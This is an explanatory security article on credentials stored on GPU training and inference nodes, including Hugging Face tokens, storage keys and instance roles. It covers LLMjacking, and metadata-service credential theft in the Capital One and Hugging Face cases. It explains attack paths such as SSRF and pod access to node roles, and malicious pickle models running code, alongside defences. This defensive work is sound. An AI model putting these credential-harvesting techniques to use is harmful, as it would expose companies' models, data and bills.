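# Credentials on GPU training and inference nodes as attack targets

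## Why do GPU nodes hold credentials?

A GPU node is a server with graphics processors (GPUs) that trains AI models or runs trained ones to answer requests (inference). It receives its software, model and training data over the network, often from restricted systems, and must send its results elsewhere before the job ends. The node therefore holds credentials, the secrets that give it access to those systems. An attacker who gets a program running on the node can often read or use them. The attacker may then copy private models and data or, if a credential also allows writing, replace a model that other machines will load.

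Such a secret is called a credential. The US standards institute NIST's glossary entry *credential* lists several definitions, the plainest being "evidence attesting to one's right to credit or authority". On a GPU node, the evidence is usually a string of characters that a program sends with its request. If the string alone is enough to get access, it is a bearer credential, and nothing ties it to its rightful owner. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for bearer tokens, states that any party in possession of one can use it to get access.

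Credentials also differ in how long they work. A long-lived key works until somebody revokes it, and *Use Temporary Credentials*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), warns that former employees may still hold keys nobody remembered to replace. A temporary credential expires by itself, typically within hours. Cloud machines usually get theirs through a role, an identity that has permissions but no password or permanent key of its own. Whoever takes on the role receives temporary credentials for it. According to AWS's *Security best practices in IAM*, AWS delivers these credentials to the rented machine, where programs built with AWS's software libraries find and use them. On an ordinary rented server, they come from the metadata service, which is available at a local network address on the machine.

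### One training job from start to finish

A hypothetical company rents 56 GPU nodes in a cloud. It uses 16 of them to fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on its own data. It gets the original from a model hub, a website where people publish models and datasets for others to download; Hugging Face runs the best-known one. It saves each finished version to a bucket, a named container of files in a cloud storage service. The other 40 nodes answer customers' requests, and each loads the newest version from that bucket whenever it starts.

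At this company, Kubernetes, the program that manages the cluster, starts a training job as a set of pods. A pod is one or more containers running together on a node, and a container is a program packaged with its libraries and partly isolated from the rest of the machine. The container starts from a file called an image, which the company keeps in a private registry, so the job first needs permission to read from that registry. Kubernetes' *Pull an Image from a Private Registry* shows one common arrangement, in which the administrator copies the registry login into the cluster as an object called a Secret. The Secret holds the login in base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key, and the same page shows how to turn it back into a user name and password.

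The node then fetches the training code, unless the image already contains it. If the code is in a private repository, the node needs a credential with read access. Teams easily grant more than that. *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles*, AWS's guide to permissions in its managed service for training and serving models, includes an example policy that lets a notebook machine both fetch code and upload changes to it.

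The job then downloads the base model from the hub. This requires a credential if the model is private or if it is gated, meaning that its publisher decides who may download it. Many public models don't require one. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* recommends a read token for downloading models or running inference and a write token for uploading a trained model. A third type, the fine-grained token, can cover a single named model. The example company only downloads from the hub, so a fine-grained token with read access to one model would be enough, although the job would also run with a write token.

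To read the dataset, the job needs permission to list and read the files in a bucket. If the company encrypts the bucket with a key that AWS manages, the job also needs permission to decrypt.

During training, the job saves checkpoints, copies of the model's current state from which it can resume after a failure, so it needs write access around the clock. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by Lablup, a company whose software runs GPU clusters, describes a 63-node cluster in South Korea that trained a 102-billion-parameter model. The cluster saved 523 checkpoints in 55 days, and in the main phase of training it saved one about every two and a quarter hours. Stored data grew by roughly 510 terabytes over the period, mostly from checkpoints. That cluster wrote to a shared file system instead of a bucket, but a job that saves to a bucket also needs write access at all hours.

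While it runs, the job sends out logs and metrics, such as its error on the training data. It needs write access to the cloud's monitoring service for this, and often also a key for an outside tracking service.

AWS's example role for a training job lets the job pull container images, list, read and write files in buckets, and send metrics and logs. The first version of the policy grants these permissions on every such resource in reach, because the field that should name particular buckets contains only an asterisk. A second, narrower version names the input data, the output location and the image repository. It still lets the job write to the input location as well as the output, so the job can overwrite its own training data.

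### One inference server

An inference server at the example company has fewer tasks. It pulls an image, loads the model from the bucket, answers requests, and sends metrics and logs. It has no reason to write to the bucket. In AWS's first, broad examples, the role for setting up a model for serving has the same permissions as the training role, except that it can't write files. AWS's *How do I resolve Amazon S3 AccessDenied errors* makes the same distinction.

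The company loads the newest version of its model, but AWS's narrow example policy for serving covers only a single model file, so a node restricted to that file could not load next week's model. The company must either update the policy at every release or grant read access to the whole folder of versions, and most administrators would presumably choose the folder. That would widen access modestly. Giving all 56 nodes one shared role would be a more serious risk, because each of the 40 machines that handle customer requests could then overwrite the model that all the others load.

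### Why the access piles up

Least privilege, the rule of granting each person or program only the permissions its task requires, would prevent this. AWS recommends it but acknowledges that customers might start with broad permissions while they find out what a job needs. Little prompts them to tighten those permissions later, because a job with too many permissions runs normally, whereas a job that lacks one stops with an error that somebody fixes that day. AWS also offers ready-made policies so that customers don't have to work out which permissions a job needs. One that it describes for SageMaker jobs covers storage, experiment tracking, publishing models, logs, network interfaces and running other cloud functions.

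All of this also applies to an ordinary web server, which commonly holds a database password and perhaps a key for a payment service. But unlike a training cluster, a web server usually runs one application for one team, and that team wrote or at least chose the code.

GPU nodes hold credentials partly because their jobs restart with nobody present. Large training jobs run in lockstep across all their GPUs, so a single failed GPU can halt the entire job, as *MoFa* (2025) explains. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a training run on 32,000 GPUs, with automation often handling the restart. Lablup's cluster recorded 17 failures in 55 days, about twice that rate per server. At these rates, the example company's 16 training nodes would have an interruption only every two to four weeks, but it could come at night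 or on a weekend. In Lablup's data, recovery by hand took from no time to 53 hours, with the long delays at night and on weekends, while automatic restarts came a median of 11 minutes after the previous attempt ended. Lablup counted 61 of these automatic retries in 12 series. Only four series got training going again, and one job failed 30 times in a row.

After each restart, the job has to open the model, the data and the checkpoints again, and no one is there to type a password or confirm a login on a phone. The node must therefore be able to authenticate by itself. It can do this without storing a long-lived key, because a role that supplies fresh temporary credentials works equally well for unattended restarts. AWS recommends using such a role.

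Long jobs also make permanent keys more tempting. A temporary credential pasted into a job at the start will expire long before a six-week run ends. Programs that use a role can renew their credentials automatically, but this takes some setup when the storage and the GPUs are with different providers, and a permanent key avoids that work. The code can also change during a long job. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs and a practice of holding back code changes until the next failure forces a restart. The code running in the third month may therefore differ a good deal from the code that somebody reviewed when granting the job its access.

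GPUs are expensive, so several people's jobs may share a node, an image or a role, which widens access further. In SageMaker, shared workspaces use a common default role, so if an administrator adds a bucket to that role for one person, everyone working under it can access the bucket. Jobs can also share tokens. AMD's AI Workbench, a platform for fine-tuning and deploying models, saves a Hugging Face token in the Kubernetes cluster and lets a project reuse it for many jobs. If any of those jobs uploads a model, the token needs write access, and every job that uses the token can then write too.

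Finally, these machines run a lot of outside code. The software list for Lablup's cluster includes a base image from NVIDIA, the Transformers and Flash Attention libraries, and a nightly development build of the machine-learning framework PyTorch, dated 30 August 2025. Code in any of these libraries runs with the same access as the training script that loads it. Models and datasets can also contain code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing machines, and that the intruder then collected cloud and cluster credentials.

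None of these conditions is unique to AI. Build servers, which compile and test software automatically, also run outside code unattended and with broad permissions. A training cluster resembles a build server more than a web server, and defenders who treat it like a web server will underestimate what it can access.

### Defeating a login and presenting a valid secret

People tend to picture a break-in as an attack on a login, in which the attacker guesses a password, tricks an employee into revealing it, or finds a flaw in the software that checks it. Defences against this are well developed. Services limit login attempts, and multifactor authentication requires a second proof, such as a code from a phone.

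A stolen machine credential lets an attacker bypass these defences. Microsoft notes that the identities of programs, unlike ordinary user accounts, can't perform multifactor authentication, often have no formal process governing their creation and removal, and need to store their secrets somewhere. A training script that uses a Hugging Face token unattended must be able to read the token, and in most setups so can any other program running in the same container under the same user. Hugging Face's tokens serve in place of a password, so a second factor on the owner's account doesn't stop a thief who already has the token. With cloud access keys, the client signs each request with the key and doesn't send the key itself, but a thief who has copied the key can sign requests too.

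Suppose an intruder copies the storage credentials from the example company's training job and uses them to download the company's dataset. The storage service finds the credentials valid and delivers the files, as it would for the job itself. The service has no vulnerability to repair, and its log shows a successful request under the company's own identity. A stronger password policy would have made no difference. The company's defence therefore has to limit who can run programs on the node, which secrets those programs can read, how much access each secret gives, and how long it stays valid.

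## Which secrets do they carry, and what does each open?

An intruder on one of the example company's nodes will look for more than storage credentials. Training and inference jobs use about ten common kinds of secret, though few nodes hold all of them. An owner can restrict many of these secrets to particular files or actions.

| Secret | What it opens | Where it usually lies | Lifetime | Can its owner narrow it? |
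|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face token | Models and datasets on the hub | Environment variable, file in the home directory, notebook | Usually until someone deletes or replaces it | Yes, down to a single model |
| Storage key | Buckets with datasets, models and checkpoints | Environment variable, file in the home directory, job description | Often no expiry date | Yes, to particular buckets and actions |
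| Signed storage link | Usually one file, with some providers a whole account | Job description, notebook, log | Minutes to years, fixed when someone creates it | Only when creating it |
| Container-registry login | Private images, sometimes with the right to replace them | Kubernetes Secret, file in the home directory | Hours to unlimited, depending on the registry | Usually, to reading or to one repository |
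| Experiment-tracker key | Settings and metrics of past jobs, sometimes data and models | Environment variable, file in the home directory | Usually until someone revokes it | Depends on the service |
| Model-provider API key | Paid use of hosted models | Environment variable, configuration file, code | Usually until someone revokes it | Often, to one project or a spending limit |
| SSH key or code-repository token | Other machines, private source code | File in the home directory | Often no expiry date | Yes, for example to one repository |
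| Database password | Customer records, training data | Environment variable, configuration file | Until someone changes it | Yes, to certain tables or to reading |
| Service-account token | The Kubernetes cluster's control interface | File that Kubernetes places in the pod | Limited and renewed automatically; an older kind never expires | Yes, through the account's permissions |
| Instance role's temporary credentials | Whatever the role allows | Metadata service | Hours, renewed automatically | Yes, through the role's permissions |

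A signed storage link is a web address that includes a signature made with storage credentials. Anyone who has the link can download or upload the file at that address until the link expires, so the link is a bearer credential. An experiment tracker is a service, usually an outside website, that records the settings and results of training jobs so a team can compare them. A hosted model runs on its provider's machines, and the provider charges the owner of the API key for each use. SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote machine from the command line, and programmers often use SSH keys to fetch code too.

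### Where the secrets lie

The same secret is often stored in several places on one machine. In an attack called Shai-Hulud 2, the attackers hid credential-stealing code in JavaScript packages. On the machines that installed those packages, each secret that still worked appeared in about eight places on average, according to *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) by GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets. These places included settings files, build outputs and the caches of programming tools. An administrator who deletes one copy has therefore probably left others.

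A training job commonly receives its secrets as environment variables, settings that a program gets when it starts and normally passes to any program it launches. A helper program that only prepares text for training therefore inherits the storage key too. Secrets saved as files in the home directory remain after the job ends. On many research clusters the home directory is on a shared file system, so a key file saved there once can be read from every node.

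If a researcher types a token into a notebook, a document that holds code and its results together, everyone who receives the notebook also receives the token. On Google's Colab service, Hugging Face recommends keeping the token in the user's personal Colab settings, and Colab then asks the user before sharing it with a notebook. A token pasted into a command is also saved in the shell history, a file of what the user has typed on the command line.

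Container images can retain secrets that their makers believe they have removed. Docker, the most widely used tool for making images, builds an image in layers and keeps the earlier ones. If one step copies in a key and a later step deletes it, anyone who can download the image can still recover the key from the earlier layer. GitGuardian scanned image registries that their owners had left open to the internet and found secrets in 18% of the images. Of the 23,000 secrets it found, 15% still worked, as did 60% of the cloud credentials. Companies that leave a registry open by mistake are unlikely to be typical, so these rates are probably lower in well-run registries. At the example company, though, a key in the shared image would reach all 56 nodes.

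A job description is the file that tells Kubernetes or another cluster manager what to run. If an engineer writes a key directly into it, anyone with permission to view the job can read the key. Many training scripts also log their settings at startup to help with debugging. If those settings include a key, the node sends it to the monitoring service with the rest of the log.

### Hugging Face tokens in detail

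Hugging Face describes a read token as giving access to the repositories its creator can read, including private ones that belong to the creator's organisation. A write token also lets its holder change every repository the creator can write to. If an engineer at the example company puts a personal read token on a node to download one gated model, that token also gives access to every private model the engineer can see.

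A fine-grained token covers only what its creator selects. Hugging Face recommends using only this type in production, with a separate token for each application so that the owner can cancel one without stopping the rest. But a fine-grained token can still be broad. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) introduced ready-made sets of permissions in July 2026, including one called Full Access. Organisations on a paid plan can choose to accept only fine-grained tokens. By default, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, they also accept read and write tokens.

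Most Python programs reach the hub through huggingface_hub, Hugging Face's client library. When a user logs in with it, the library saves the token to a file in a hidden folder in the home directory. A second file stores tokens by name, for users who have several. The library can also pass the token to git's credential helper, which stores logins for the code-management tool git, as an older version of the login code in GeneNetwork's public software archive shows. One login may therefore leave three copies of the token.

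Until May 2026, the library also created both of its token files with Python's default permissions, which on most systems let every account on the machine read a new file. Another user or program that could get into the home directory could read the token and act on the hub as its owner, according to Aikido's *huggingface-hub is vulnerable to Information Disclosure*. Aikido, a security company, lists versions 0.10.0 to 1.15.0 as affected and rates the flaw a medium risk. Version 1.16.0 fixed it, and Hugging Face's release notes, *pypi huggingface-hub 1.16.0*, acknowledge that the command-line tools of GitHub, AWS and Google Cloud already restricted such files to their owner.

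The flaw's severity depended on the machine. On a GPU server shared by a research group, any member could take a colleague's token unless the colleague's home directory was closed to others. In a container where everything runs as a single user, the flaw made no difference because every program could already read the file. For the same reason, the fix doesn't protect a token from malicious code inside the owner's own job.

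Version 1.16.0 of the library tightens an existing file's permissions only when it next saves a token, so a job that only reads its token may never trigger the change. Logging in again would trigger it. On a machine with several users, the owner should also replace the token, because someone may already have copied it.

Ordinary Hugging Face tokens work until somebody deletes or refreshes them. Hugging Face's *pypi huggingface-hub 1.19.0*, from June 2026, added a way for automated build services to obtain tokens that last one hour and cover one repository, so those services no longer need to store a token. A training job on a rented node generally still needs a stored token if it uses anything private or gated on the hub.

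### What a thief gains from reading and copying

Read access to a bucket is enough to steal a model stored in it. Suppose the example company's model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in 2 bytes. The model then takes up 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. A thief can copy it in about two minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, or in about 19 minutes at 1 gigabit per second.

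Real transfers are usually somewhat slower because the storage service and the receiving disk also limit the speed, but a defender would still have very little time to notice the download and stop it. Short-lived credentials don't solve this problem on their own, because a thief could copy the model 32 times in one hour at the higher speed.

Checkpoints are larger than finished models because they usually also hold the internal state of the training procedure. Each checkpoint in the training run that Lablup described took up about one terabyte. A thief with the same 10-gigabit connection would need almost five days to copy all the checkpoints from that run, but only about 13 minutes to copy the latest, which is normally the one worth having.

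A stolen model's value depends on how much of it is private. If the company has only lightly fine-tuned a public model, the thief could have downloaded most of it for free. If the company sells access to its own model, the weights are the product, and a thief who has them can run the model without paying the company or being subject to its usage limits and monitoring. Stolen datasets can do more lasting harm than a stolen key, because the company can replace the key within minutes but can't make its customers' records secret again.

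An experiment-tracker key can expose training data as well as charts. *Exposure Report*, a November 2025 study by the cloud-security company Wiz, describes tracker keys belonging to employees of a leading AI company that exposed the training data of many private models. Wiz also found a Hugging Face token from the same AI company that gave access to about 1,000 private models. The token was in a deleted fork, or copy, of a code repository.

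Other secrets are valuable mainly because they lead to more secrets. A registry login gives access to images, whose layers may contain keys. A code-repository token gives access to source code, and GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of companies' internal repositories, against 5.6% of public ones. It attributes the gap to programmers being less careful with code they don't expect outsiders to see. A service-account token may let its holder read the Secrets of other jobs in the same cluster, if an administrator has given the account that permission. An SSH key may give access to another machine. The attackers in the ShadowRay campaign, which targeted clusters running the job-distribution software Ray, stole several of these kinds of secrets at once.

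### Selling access to hosted models

Private weights are valuable, but a thief has to find a use or a buyer for them. A thief can more easily make money from a key to a hosted model, because many people want cheap access to the best models and the key's owner pays the bill. Security researchers call using stolen keys this way LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs).

The company Sysdig named the practice in May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes attackers who broke into a machine running an outdated version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, and stole its cloud credentials. Their software could test credentials for ten AI services. Sysdig also found signs of a proxy, a server that forwards customers' requests to the models through the stolen accounts. This lets the thieves sell access without revealing the credentials to their customers.

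Brucato also calculated that such a theft could cost the victim $46,080 a day in the worst case. Providers charge by the token, here a short piece of text rather than a credential. AWS allowed 500,000 tokens a minute for Anthropic's Claude 2, at an average price of 1.6 cents per thousand, or $8 a minute. The daily figure assumes that the thief uses the full allowance around the clock in each of four AWS regions. No victim in the article had received such a bill. By September of that year, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) had raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day. The attackers had also begun trying to switch on models that the victim had never enabled.

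Real bills have since reached that level. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. In some cases, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*). The victims included banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies on three continents. Some accumulated $1 million in charges before anyone cut off the access (David, 2026, *LLMjacking*). These companies' losses were serious enough to call in investigators, so the figures show how large the losses can get but are a poor guide to a typical theft.

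The bills grow so large partly because many providers charge only at the end of a period and don't limit how much an account can use, according to Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In cases it handled, thieves connected exposed credentials to a resale service within minutes, and the charges came to nearly $1 million before the victim stopped the theft. Unit 42 says victims have very little chance of getting the money back.

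The resale services now look much like ordinary businesses. Unit 42 found that many advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao and that their customers include developers looking for low prices. David describes one called Jet Night that offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, and Google believes it runs on stolen keys. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* documents a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 providers and reports 35,000 attack sessions linked to the campaign, an average of 972 a day. Morin (2026) notes in *LLMjacking* that the same campaign also searched the internet for AI servers that required no login, so a reseller can sell access to a badly configured inference node without using stolen credentials.

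A company that trains its own models can still lose money this way. Teams often use a hosted model to write or grade training examples, and the key for that model then sits in the job's environment next to the storage key. On AWS there may not be a separate key, because one set of credentials can open both the storage buckets and Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026) examines tools that check lists of stolen AWS credentials for ones that work with Bedrock. So a thief who gets a storage key from a GPU node may well check whether it also gives access to a language model. If the job never uses Bedrock, removing that permission from the node's credentials won't affect it.

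### How many secrets leak

Most of the available counts of leaked credentials come from searches of public websites, chiefly GitHub, where programmers sometimes publish a key along with their code. In 2023 Lasso Security searched GitHub and Hugging Face for tokens and tested them. According to NHI Mgmt Group, it found 1,681 that still worked, which gave access to 723 organisations' accounts. Of these tokens, 655 (nearly 40%) allowed writing, so a stranger could have used them to change a model or dataset as well as read it.

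Later counts are far higher, but they cover many more services. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in public GitHub code in 2025, 81% more than the year before. The total for all kinds of secret was 28.65 million, up 34%. Part of the rise for AI services may come from better detection, because GitGuardian added many detectors for AI keys that year and now recognises some secrets it would previously have counted as generic. Leaks of Hugging Face tokens stayed about level, while leaks of keys for the experiment tracker Weights & Biases grew by 114%.

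Wiz searched more thoroughly but among far fewer companies. It took the 50 private AI companies on a *Forbes* list, left out the few with no presence on GitHub, and found working secrets from 65% of the rest. Besides the companies' current code, it searched old versions, deleted copies and employees' personal repositories. One company with a leak had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub. Almost half of Wiz's warnings failed to arrive or got no answer.

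Many leaked secrets also keep working for years. When GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. It suspects that owners hesitate to replace a key when they don't know which systems depend on it.

All of these are counts of public leaks, so a defender can't use them to work out which secrets are on a GPU node. A key may stay on a node for years without appearing on GitHub, and many of the leaked keys were probably never on a GPU node. The Shai-Hulud 2 data are more useful here because the malicious packages collected secrets directly from machines. GitGuardian counted 33,185 different secrets from 6,943 machines. At least 3,760 of those secrets still worked when it tested them, or roughly one for every two machines. About 30% of the machines held more than ten secrets, and 5% held over 100.

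Of those machines, 59% were build servers and the rest were mostly programmers' own computers. Since training clusters work much like build servers, a similar spread on GPU nodes would be unsurprising. But the attack reached only machines that installed JavaScript packages, which training jobs rarely need, and build servers are more likely than GPU nodes to hold keys for publishing code. The working secrets in the sample included 581 ordinary GitHub personal access tokens and only 104 fine-grained ones, which can be limited to narrower access.

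## How do instance roles work, and how are they taken?

An instance role is a role that an administrator attaches to a cloud machine. Programs on the machine get the role's temporary credentials from the metadata service, which doesn't normally check which program is requesting them. An intruder who can reach the service can therefore get the credentials without searching any files.

### From request to credentials

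When the example company's training script saves a checkpoint to the bucket, it calls AWS's software library, which looks for a key in the environment variables and the home directory. If the library finds none, it contacts the metadata service at a fixed address that only software on the machine can reach.

In the current version of the service, the library first requests a session token, which works as a temporary password for the metadata service alone. The token can last from one second to six hours, according to AWS's *IMDSv2*. The library then presents this session token to request the role's credentials. The service returns a key identifier, a secret key, a security token and an expiry time, as AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* shows. The library signs its request to the bucket with the secret key and attaches the security token. If the signature is valid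 and the role permits writing, the storage service saves the checkpoint.

On EC2, AWS's service for rented machines, these credentials usually last about six hours. AWS makes a new set available at least five minutes before the old one expires, and the library collects it automatically. A six-week training run therefore uses roughly 170 sets without anyone on the team handling them. A program can also start its own role session, which lasts an hour by default and twelve at most, according to an answer in AWS re:Post's *Renewing AWS credentials*.

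The credentials also work on other computers, which AWS mentions as a way to test permissions. Using them elsewhere requires only the key identifier, the secret key and the security token, all of which a thief gets in one reply.

### Capital One and the second version

The first version of Amazon's metadata service didn't require a session token, so an ordinary web request to the right address could retrieve the credentials. Any server that fetches links supplied by its users could therefore expose them. Suppose the example company's model can describe pictures, and its inference server downloads whatever picture link a customer sends. A customer could send the address of the metadata service instead. A carelessly written server would fetch the credentials and might include them in its answer or in an error message. This weakness is called server-side request forgery, and an attacker can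 exploit it without running any program on the node.

In March 2019 an intruder broke into the US bank Capital One in much this way. A misconfigured firewall in front of a web application let the intruder's requests reach the metadata service, which returned the credentials of the firewall's role. According to the FBI's criminal complaint, the intruder used that role to list more than 700 storage folders or buckets and copy data from some of them. The data covered about 106 million people in the United States and Canada. The bank learned of the breach in July from an outsider's email. The firewall had no obvious need to read credit-card applications, and with a narrower role the same mistake would have exposed far less data.

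AWS released the second version, IMDSv2, in November 2019, four months after Capital One disclosed its breach. AWS's announcement, *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*, doesn't name the bank, but the first weakness it discusses is a misconfigured web application firewall.

Version 2 defends against such mistakes in three ways. A program has to request the session token with a PUT, a type of web request that ordinary websites seldom use. When AWS examined misconfigured firewalls, the vast majority didn't let PUT requests through. The service also refuses a token to any request carrying the header that proxies normally add when they forward traffic. A hop limit controls how many network devices the reply with the token may pass through. At the original default of 1, the reply can't leave the machine, even if the machine is accidentally set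 up as a router.

Google's and Azure's metadata services require a fixed header in each request and reject forwarded requests, but unlike version 2 of AWS's service, they don't require the caller to obtain a session token first. *State of Cloud Security* (2024), from the cloud monitoring vendor Datadog, treats these protections as analogous to version 2 and notes that both providers enforce them by default. AWS argues that a fixed header is weaker because it has found many real flaws that let an attacker set the headers as well as the address. AWS has a commercial interest in that comparison, but its reasoning seems sound, because the fixed header is public and the same for everyone, while the session token is secret and new each time.

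These differences matter when an outsider tricks a server into making a request, and version 2 would probably have stopped the Capital One intruder. They matter much less when malicious code is already running on the machine, because it can add the header or request a token just as the legitimate library does, and AWS sets no limit on the number of sessions. Version 2 therefore won't stop a malicious Python package inside a training job.

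### How many machines require version 2

In 2019, AWS described the first version as "fully secure" and left both versions available by default, so each customer had to decide whether to refuse version 1 requests. Most customers kept accepting them for years. Datadog Security Labs' *Misconfiguration spotlight* found in September 2022 that as many as 93% of EC2 machines still did. Datadog Security Labs' *From detection to enforcement* reports that the share requiring version 2 was 21% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) puts it at about half by October 2025. The November 2026 edition of that study has no newer figure. All these numbers come from Datadog's customers, who pay for monitoring and may well be more careful than average.

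Incompatible software explains only part of the delay. In 2024, Datadog found that 70% of the machines had used only version 2 in the previous two weeks. More than half of those could have refused version 1 without breaking anything but still accepted it, because their owners hadn't changed the setting. Of the machines launched in the two weeks before the count, 42% required version 2, compared with 10% of those more than a year old.

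GPU nodes are probably more likely than the average EC2 machine to require version 2 of the metadata service. Newly released EC2 machine types support only version 2, as Latacora's *ECS on EC2* (2025) notes, and companies that train models tend to want recent hardware. A company that still rents older GPU machines has to check whether they also accept version 1. Changing the default for the whole account isn't enough, because existing machines keep their old setting. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* also explains that a setting chosen at launch overrides the account's default, so an old launch template that allows both versions will keep producing machines that accept both.

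### Why a pod can use the node's role

Kubernetes lets pods from different jobs share a node, but the instance role belongs to the whole machine. A pod's traffic leaves through the node, so unless something blocks it, a pod's request to the metadata service looks like it came from the machine, and the service returns the node's credentials. *Privilege escalation in AWS Elastic Kubernetes Service* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2023) points out that even a pod with almost no permissions of its own then has the same access to AWS as the node.

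The node's role usually has more permissions than any one pod needs, because it has to cover every job that might run on the node. In the example company's cluster, Kubernetes might place an inference pod on a training node with spare capacity. If the training nodes' role can write to the bucket, the inference pod can overwrite the model, even though nobody granted the pod that permission.

In EKS, AWS's managed Kubernetes service, a node also uses its role to identify itself to the cluster, so anyone with the role's credentials can impersonate the node. Kubernetes limits what a node may do, but Trinh and Nguyen found that they could still obtain the service-account tokens of other pods on the same node. If one of those pods had administrator rights, its token gave them the same rights. They add that this works even if the role has no AWS permissions left, because the cluster checks only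 the role's identity. Narrowing a node's access to storage is therefore worthwhile but doesn't prevent this attack.

In 2024, Wiz showed what such access could expose at Hugging Face, which let any user upload a model and run it on the company's machines. Wiz uploaded a model in pickle, a Python file format that can contain code as well as data, and the code ran when Hugging Face's service loaded the model. The code ran in a pod on EKS that could reach the node's metadata service, so Wiz was able to take the node's role and use it to identify itself to the cluster. This required the cluster's name, which Wiz couldn't guess but found using another of the role's default permissions. Wiz could then list the cluster's pods and read secrets, which it says could have given it access to other customers' private models.

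Wiz recommended version 2 of the metadata service, with a hop limit that keeps pods from reaching it. Hugging Face replied that it had resolved all the issues involved in the attack, started using Wiz's monitoring products, and more strictly isolated the areas where models run from the rest of its systems. It kept accepting pickle files because much of the AI community still used them. The repair evidently didn't protect every node permanently, since an intruder again took a node's role from the metadata service at Hugging Face in July 2026, according to a later update by Trinh and Nguyen.

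### Giving each pod its own identity

The remedy has two parts, and a company needs both. The first is to give each pod its own role. On EKS, an agent program on every node supplies each pod with credentials for the role an administrator has assigned to it, as AWS's *Understand how EKS Pod Identity works* describes. Google's equivalent is Workload Identity Federation, and Azure's is Entra Workload ID. Tafani-Dereeper recommends both in place of stored keys.

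The other part is to block pods from the metadata service. Without this, a pod with its own narrow role can still request the node's broad one. AWS warns that the pod's containers may then also be able to get the credentials of other pods on the node. If an administrator only sets up pod identities, legitimate programs will use narrower roles, but an intruder will have as much access as before.

A hop limit of 1 can stop a container with its own virtual network from getting a session token. The container is one hop further from the metadata service than a program running directly on the node, so the reply with the token never reaches it. Datadog Security Labs' *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* recommends setting this limit and requiring version 2 of the service. The limit applies only to the reply that carries the token, so it doesn't help on a machine that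 still accepts version 1, which requires no token.

By contrast, AWS's Amazon Linux 2023 image requires version 2 but sets the hop limit to 2 so that software in containers can reach the metadata service. AWS's *Configure instance metadata options for new instances* also tells customers to choose 2 for machines that will host containers. This avoids breaking programs that depend on the service, but a company that follows the advice can require version 2 on every machine and still let any pod collect the node's credentials. Latacora, which studied the same problem in ECS, another AWS container service, concludes that administrators must block containers from the metadata service. This is the better advice for a cluster that runs third-party models and packages. The company can first move any program that relies on the node's role to a pod identity and then lower the hop limit.

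Pods that use the node's own network instead of a virtual one remain exceptions. They are as close to the service as any other program on the machine, and AWS states that they always have access. Training jobs that span several nodes sometimes run this way for faster communication. The example company's 16 training nodes may therefore stay exposed after the 40 inference nodes are safe, so the role on those 16 nodes should have no access to the bucket.

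Pod identities make it easy to give each workload its own role. Training pods get a role that can read the dataset and write checkpoints, and inference pods get one that can only read released models. The node's role keeps the permissions needed to join the cluster, connect the network and pull images. An intruder in an inference pod can still copy the model but can't replace it.

This holds only while the intruder stays inside the container. AWS's *Harden Kubernetes RBAC in Amazon EKS* warns that a process that escapes its container may reach the credentials of other pods on the same node. Those pods include the storage and networking helpers that run on every node, often with broad permissions. Keeping training and inference on separate nodes limits what an escaped process can reach.

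### Permissions that arrive by default

Stolen role credentials are more dangerous when the role has more permissions, and many roles have default permissions that nobody at the company chose. Cloud providers often create a role automatically when a customer first sets up a service. *Shadow Roles*, a 2025 study by Aqua Security, which sells cloud-security software, examined several such roles on AWS and found that they had access to every storage bucket in the account.

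SageMaker's quick setup created a role that could read and write files in any bucket. The default roles for AWS's data-processing services Glue and EMR came with full access to storage, as did the role that Ray, the job-distribution software, creates when it sets up machines on AWS. Ray's developers had written that permission into the source code, so each new user of that setup got it automatically. Aqua suggests projects do this to avoid breaking anything and to spare users from listing the buckets they need.

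Access to all storage puts other services at risk as well as data, because many services keep the scripts they run in buckets. Aqua tested this by uploading a malicious model to Hugging Face and loading it into SageMaker. SageMaker automatically ran the model's code file under the default role, and the code inserted a backdoor into scripts that Glue stored elsewhere in the account. Turning off remote code in Hugging Face's Transformers library didn't prevent this, because that setting doesn't control SageMaker's own loading step. In Aqua's worst case, an attacker gains control of the whole account by altering a template that an administrator later uses to set up new systems.

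Aqua Security reported the roles to AWS, which responded quickly. AWS limited SageMaker's default role to the buckets created during setup, narrowed the Glue and EMR roles, and emailed affected customers that they had to restrict their existing roles themselves. An account set up before the change may therefore still have the old permissions. The Ray project hadn't replied to Aqua when the study was published.

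Broad roles were also common outside these services. In September 2024, 17.6% of EC2 machines had excessive access to data, such as permission to read every bucket in the account, according to Datadog. On Google Cloud, a default identity let 13% of machines edit their whole project and another 20% read all of its storage. About 10% of EKS clusters had a node role that Datadog classed as dangerous. These figures are two years old and cover all kinds of machines, so the rate among GPU nodes could differ.

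If the example company had started with a few notebooks in SageMaker's quick setup in 2024 and later reused the role from that setup for its cluster, all 56 nodes could now write to every bucket the company owns, including those with customer records and backups. The company can check by listing the roles its nodes use and their creation dates.

### Do temporary credentials solve the problem?

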